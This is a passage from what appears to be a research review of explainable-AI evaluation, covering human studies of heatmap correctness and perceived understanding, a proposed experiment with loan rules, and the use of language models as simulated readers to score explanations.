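Kares and colleagues checked whether people made better estimates for the objects whose highlights had better computed scores. They ran 21 tests, one for each combination of seven scores and three methods, and 12 were significant. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in seven. The three faithfulness scores had two significant results in each direction. I think this is weak evidence for either direction, because each test rests on only 12 kinds of object, and the analysis allowed for differences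 between people but not for some objects being harder to judge than others.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen also found that computed scores correlated poorly with how well people and an AI classified images together. When telling dog breeds apart, teams that saw highlights did worse than the AI alone.

None of these studies could isolate the effect of correctness, because the methods they compared differ in many other ways. Grad-CAM colours soft patches, Guided Backpropagation traces edges and LIME cuts out whole sections of the picture. If people do better with Grad-CAM, patches may just be easier to read. With only six methods, a correlation on any one task also has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant. The computed scores only estimate correctness, and a score based on deleting pixels, for example, favours methods that work by deleting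 pixels. People can also often tell what a picture shows without any help, although Colin's group reduced this problem for the animals by choosing images so that the classifier got half of them wrong.

Baer's group also discuss three experiments that did control correctness, on bird identification, architectural styles and logic puzzles. Wrong explanations lowered performance in all three. But these experiments only compared right explanations with wrong ones, and they measured how well people did the task with the AI's help. People may have done worse because they trusted the AI too much or too little, not because they misunderstood it.

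The weak correlations are consistent with the experiment with wavy lines. Existing methods may differ only slightly in correctness, and even with everything else held constant, 51 people per group were too few to detect a difference between explanations that were 85% and 100% correct. A developer who raises a method's correctness score from 0.85 to 0.90 therefore has no good evidence that readers will notice.

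### Feeling that one understands

As heatmaps became less accurate, people's ratings of their own understanding fell more slowly than their actual understanding. In the experiment with wavy lines, 59% of people shown fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among people shown heatmaps with 55% overlap, 37% agreed, although that group scored barely above chance.

Ratings correlated with scores only when the heatmaps were fully correct, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43 for the five statements people rated. At the other levels of correctness, most correlations were close to zero. Baer's group suggest that ratings may be least informative about understanding in the cases where that information would be most useful. This result was exploratory, and in groups of about 50, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from -0.28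 to 0.28.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, having found that people think they know how bicycles or tides work until someone asks them to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI. Their participants examined a random forest that predicts whether borrowers will default. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with each cell shaded red or blue according to how much that detail raised or lowered the predicted risk.

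Forty people took part with a researcher present and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

| Stage | Online | With a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the AI's predictions | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
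| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, people answered 2.66 test questions correctly online and 2.85 with a researcher, while guessing would give 1.86. The explanations raised the online group's ratings by 0.42 points, but by the end their ratings were lower than before they had seen any explanation.

The original illusion appears when people try to explain something and find that they can't. Chromik and colleagues saw this clearly only in sessions with a researcher in the room, where participants spent longer on their written answers. Online, participants hardly changed their ratings of their own understanding until they learned how badly they had done on the test. But bad marks would lower almost anyone's rating, even if they understood the model reasonably well and found the questions hard. The study also had no group that took the test without explanations, so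 it shows that people overrated their understanding but not that the explanations caused this.

Confidence in single answers can be just as uninformative. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged from highlighted images which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and were very confident in roughly the same share of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

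Language models now make it easy to add fluent text to any explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of charts produced by other methods, such as rankings of a model's most important features. Each of their 128 participants saw charts with and without the text, in seven scenarios. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. Ratings rose in every scenario, and they rose most among people who had seen the fewest such charts before.

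This could mean that the text helped people read the charts, or only that it made them feel they could. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't measure what people actually understood. Their statistical analysis suggests that people trusted the AI more because they felt they understood it better. If that feeling is wrong, the extra trust is a drawback. There is some reason to worry, since *Overconfidence without Understanding*, an experiment with 102 university students, reports that explanations from an AI chatbot increase the illusion of explanatory depth. The text on the charts may have had a different effect, and asking people a few prediction questions after each chart would have been a simple way to find out.

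### Would rules and granules give the same result?

The experiment with wavy lines used heatmaps and a simple pattern, with a simulated AI instead of a trained model. The simulated AI was never wrong, so people who learned the task had also learned how the AI behaved. Baer's group say other kinds of explanation may behave differently. Any claim that fuzzy rules need to be, for example, 80% correct before they help people would be a guess.

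There are reasons to expect a different result with rules. A reader has to work out the rule from a heatmap, and a badly placed heatmap may prevent her from ever finding it, whereas a surrogate model's rules are already written out. If she applies them exactly, she will predict the black box's output correctly as often as the surrogate agrees with it, so her score should fall steadily as agreement falls rather than collapse at some threshold. She can't tell from the rules how often the two models agree, and Xuan and colleagues list this fidelity among the things that a surrogate's rules omit.

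Suppose an AI refuses every applicant whose debt repayments take more than 50% of income, and the explanation is "the AI refuses people with high debt". The explanation's computed correctness depends on whether the analyst defines "high" as over 50%, over 65% or over 95%. But the reader sees the same sentence in each case, so a better definition can't help the reader unless the explanation includes it.

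An experiment could test all this with the same imaginary AI. The applicants' debts would be spread evenly from 0% to 100% of income, so the AI would refuse half the applicants. Four groups would read a rule with a printed boundary.

| Printed rule | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|
| Refuses if debt is high (over 50%) | 100% |
| Refuses if debt is high (over 65%) | 85% |
| Refuses if debt is high (over 80%) | 70% |
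| Refuses if debt is high (over 95%) | 55% |

The rules have the same length and wording, so only their correctness differs. A fifth group would read "refuses if debt is high" with no number, and a sixth would get no explanation. Everyone would then predict the AI's decisions on new applicants.

Half of each group should see the AI's answer after every training trial, and half should not. Without that feedback, people cannot discover that a rule is wrong, so their scores should follow the agreement column. With feedback, someone who has read "over 65%" will soon see the AI refuse applicants at 55% and 60%, and may move the boundary. A slightly wrong rule would then do little harm, but people might abandon a very wrong one, and the results would look like a threshold.

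The groups would have to be larger than in the original experiment. If scores varied as much as they did there, an 80% chance of detecting the unresolved 6.6-point difference between 85% and 100% would require about 125 people per group, or 750 for all six groups.

If the result held up, the next step would be to use a trained model and real surrogates, whose mistakes are rarely so orderly. The loan surrogate described earlier made most of its mistakes on refusals, so a reader who learned its rules would do well on a random sample of applicants but badly on those who were refused.

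## Using language models in place of human participants

Tests with people are too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to compare dozens of explanation methods. Some researchers therefore use a program instead of a person to predict the explained model's output. The program is either a general-purpose language model with the explanation in its prompt or a smaller model trained on explanations.

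### Two kinds of simulated reader

A test with a language model, called the simulator, follows the same plan as a test with people:

1. Collect inputs, the explained model's outputs and the explanations.
2. Give the simulator a description of the task and, usually, some examples of inputs with the model's outputs.
3. Ask it to predict the model's outputs for other inputs, and record the share it gets right.
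4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the explanations included.
5. Subtract the first score from the second.

The difference is the explanation's score. The inputs in step 3 can be new, as in forward simulation, or altered versions of the examples, as in counterfactual simulation.

The second procedure trains a small model, the student, to imitate the explained model, the teacher:

1. Train one student on the teacher's outputs alone.
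2. Train another on the same outputs and the explanations.
3. Test both on new inputs, and count how often each gives the teacher's answer.

The score is again the difference between the two results. It measures whether explanations help a network learn to imitate the teacher, while the first procedure measures whether a language model can use an explanation as soon as it is given one.

### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

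Suppose a bank tests an explanation of its loan model on 1,000 applicants, and a simulator given the explanation predicts 88% of the model's decisions correctly. Without the explanation, the simulator still predicts 86% correctly, because it learned from its training text that banks refuse people with heavy debts. The explanation therefore accounts for at most 2 of the 88 percentage points.

The choice of test cases can hide this. Suppose the loan model follows common sense for 860 applicants and departs from it for 140. Without the explanation, the simulator always gives the common-sense answer and scores 86%. With the explanation, it also predicts 20 of the 140 departures correctly and scores 88%. If half the test cases were departures, the same simulator would score 50% without the explanation and 57% with it, which is too low to show that it can predict the model.

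*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests on text classifiers, including one that guesses people's professions from their biographies. The tests covered three kinds of explanation: lists of words describing patterns inside the classifier (concepts), importance scores for each word, and written rationales. Each test had 20 example texts and 20 new ones. The classifier mislabeled about half of these 40 texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score about 50%.

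Simulators that received only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several data sets. To score that high, they had to repeat at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Ambiguous texts probably caused both to make the same mistakes.

Adding explanations to the prompt had little effect. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised the score by one to three points. Rationales did not reliably improve it, and word scores helped only one simulator significantly. For the fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, all three kinds of explanation lowered the average score. The simulators mostly gave the same answers whatever the prompt contained, and 77% to 90% of predictions were the same between any two types of prompt.

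The clearest case was a set of film reviews. Simulators given only the class names identified a review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time, but simulators matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time, whatever the prompt. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output. Poché and colleagues also told one simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed, and this generally lowered its scores. Simulators may still use explanations in some cases. The gains from explanations were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't easily find the answer by itself.

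An earlier remedy was to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "class 1" and the simulator has to learn what class 1 is. To test this, Poché's group invented a useless explanation that only names the class. It made a difference of 0.2 points when the names were visible, but when they were hidden it beat every real method, scoring 2.2 points above the best one and 13.8 above the prompts without explanations. Hiding names can therefore raise an explanation's score because it reveals which label is which. A fuzzy rule could also reveal this, since "if glucose is high, then class 1" suggests that class 1 is diabetes.

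Poché's group recommend including this useless explanation as a baseline, using several simulators, choosing tasks that general knowledge can't solve, and testing more of the classifier's mistakes. Testing more mistakes exposes a bypass but doesn't prevent one, as the film reviews show. None of their simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or reasoned before answering. More capable simulators might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task without them.

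### People and language models on the same questions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave counterfactual simulation tests to both people and language models. GPT-4 answered yes/no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. The people and models then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. Twenty-eight volunteers worked on 50 questions, each with seven related questions. The language models were GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. Models used as simulators in this way are usually called judges.

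On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5's score by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, but people's by only 2. These gains aren't comparable, because people had to guess when unsure, while the models could decline to answer, which counted as wrong. The table shows the effect for GPT-4.1 in one condition, in which GPT-4 wrote the related questions and explained its answers step by step.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
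|---|---|---|
| People: correct | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| People: confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| GPT-4.1: answered | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4.1: correct, of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4.1: correct, of those it answered | 86.0% | 88.1% |

Much of the judge's gain came from answering more often. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its score would have risen by about 7 points instead of 15.

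Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help both people and judges to predict GPT-4. The evidence is weak for people. Their accuracy rose by 2 percentage points, or seven more correct answers in 350, and the paper reports no significance test. Everyone also did the part without explanations first, so practice could have contributed to the gain. People's confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale.

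People and judges often disagreed about individual questions. The paper's overall agreement figures are 60.1% without explanations and 59.1% with them, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. According to the appendix, these figures are for GPT-3.5. The corresponding results for GPT-4.1 average 56.6% in both cases, so the stronger judge agreed with people slightly less often. Either judge's prediction is therefore a poor guide to what a person would predict.

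Participants also wrote down their reasons. They tended to do well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, as an if-then rule does. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them from a right answer to a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

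### Which explanations help a simulator most

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared feature attributions put into words with rationales written by the models themselves. Three small language models answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The judge, GPT-5-mini, was given a passage, a model's answer to one question and sometimes an explanation of that answer. It then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the average gain across the three models, in percentage points of exactly matching answers.

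| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage, quoted | 13.8 |
| The same sentence with its most influential words | 8.6 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 3.5 |
| The influential text, reworded by a language model | 2.1 |
| The most influential word alone | −0.3 |

Fluent rewording added little. People might have judged it differently, since fluent text raised perceived understanding in the study by Truss and colleagues.

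Only part of the large gain from step-by-step reasoning comes from information about the model. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's score by 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted. In one example, the judge had to predict a model's answer about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning pointed out that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The judge could have found this out from the passage alone.

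In the same paper, Hong and Roth trained students, and step-by-step reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved them. With step-by-step reasoning, the students' gains and the judge's gains tended to rise and fall together across models, but with attributions the relationship was weaker or reversed. Each correlation is based on only six pairs of numbers, from three models and two ways of scoring answers. Still, an attribution that helps a judge may not help a student, so a developer can't treat the two scores as interchangeable.

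A trained student can also do better with some explanations for reasons that have nothing to do with people. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) tested maps showing how much each word of a sentence contributed to each word of its translation. The maps were inserted into the student's attention, the part of the network that sets how much weight each word gets. Maps taken from the teacher's attention were among those that helped the student most.

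The program had access to the finished translation when it computed these maps, so a map could contain information about the words the student had to produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues therefore use the scores only to compare methods. They also found that maps helped the student more if another network could easily learn to reproduce their highest values. This suggests that the score depends partly on how well a map suits a neural network, and a human translator may still be unable to read such a map.

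In the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats such scores as one kind of evidence among several. Sun compares three kinds of highlighting (single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases) on several properties, partly using a trained agent model. Pairs of phrases did best on most properties, but one measure of faithfulness traded off against agreement with what people had highlighted, and no single automatic score was enough to determine which kind was best.

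### Predicting what people will say about an explanation

Language models can also predict how people rate explanations. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight scales, including satisfaction, feasibility, trust and understandability. They then had language models predict the ratings, grouped into three classes. The models were right up to 63% of the time without extra training, and up to 85% after further training (fine-tuning) on some of the ratings.

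A developer could use such a model to find suggestions that people will consider unrealistic, such as advice to become younger. The model can't measure how well people can predict outputs, because the raters never had to do this. On the understandability scale, they reported whether they felt they had understood the phrasing. Domnich and colleagues also worded all 30 explanations as clearly as they could, so the data contained few examples of confusing text. Even a model that predicted opinions perfectly would repeat people's mistakes, such as when people in the beer survey rated a less useful explanation as more informative.

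### What a simulated score can be used for

Simulators are best used to screen explanations before recruiting people. If an explanation doesn't help any of several capable simulators, it may contain no usable information, and the developer can revise it without much expense. But the simulators may also have answered without using a good explanation. The developer should therefore also test an explanation that certainly contains the answer, such as the complete rules with their thresholds and the method of combining them. If that doesn't raise the score either, the test can't detect a useful explanation, and its other results are weak evidence about the explanations being screened.

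None of these six works tested fuzzy rules or other granules, although labelled rules would make it easy to detect when a simulator bypasses the explanation. A researcher could swap "high" and "low" throughout the bank's rules and rerun the test. A simulator that used the rules would then predict refusal for many rich applicants with small debts, while one that relied on general knowledge would answer much as before.

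The researcher could also give the simulator the rules with and without the range each word covers. A much lower score without the ranges would suggest that the labels don't match ordinary usage or are too vague to apply. This would be a quick first check on semantic cointension, but a simulator may apply a label like "high debt" differently than a loan applicant would.

A good simulated score can't show that a person would understand the explanation. Spillner and colleagues found that people often barely look at an explanation, whereas a simulator processes the whole prompt. A simulator can also combine ten rules without fatigue, and it may draw on information about lending or medicine that the reader doesn't have. Before using its score to estimate human understanding, researchers would have to show that simulators and people rank the same explanations in the same order. They would have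 to show this for the same kind of explanation and reader, so they would need to test fuzzy rules on people first.
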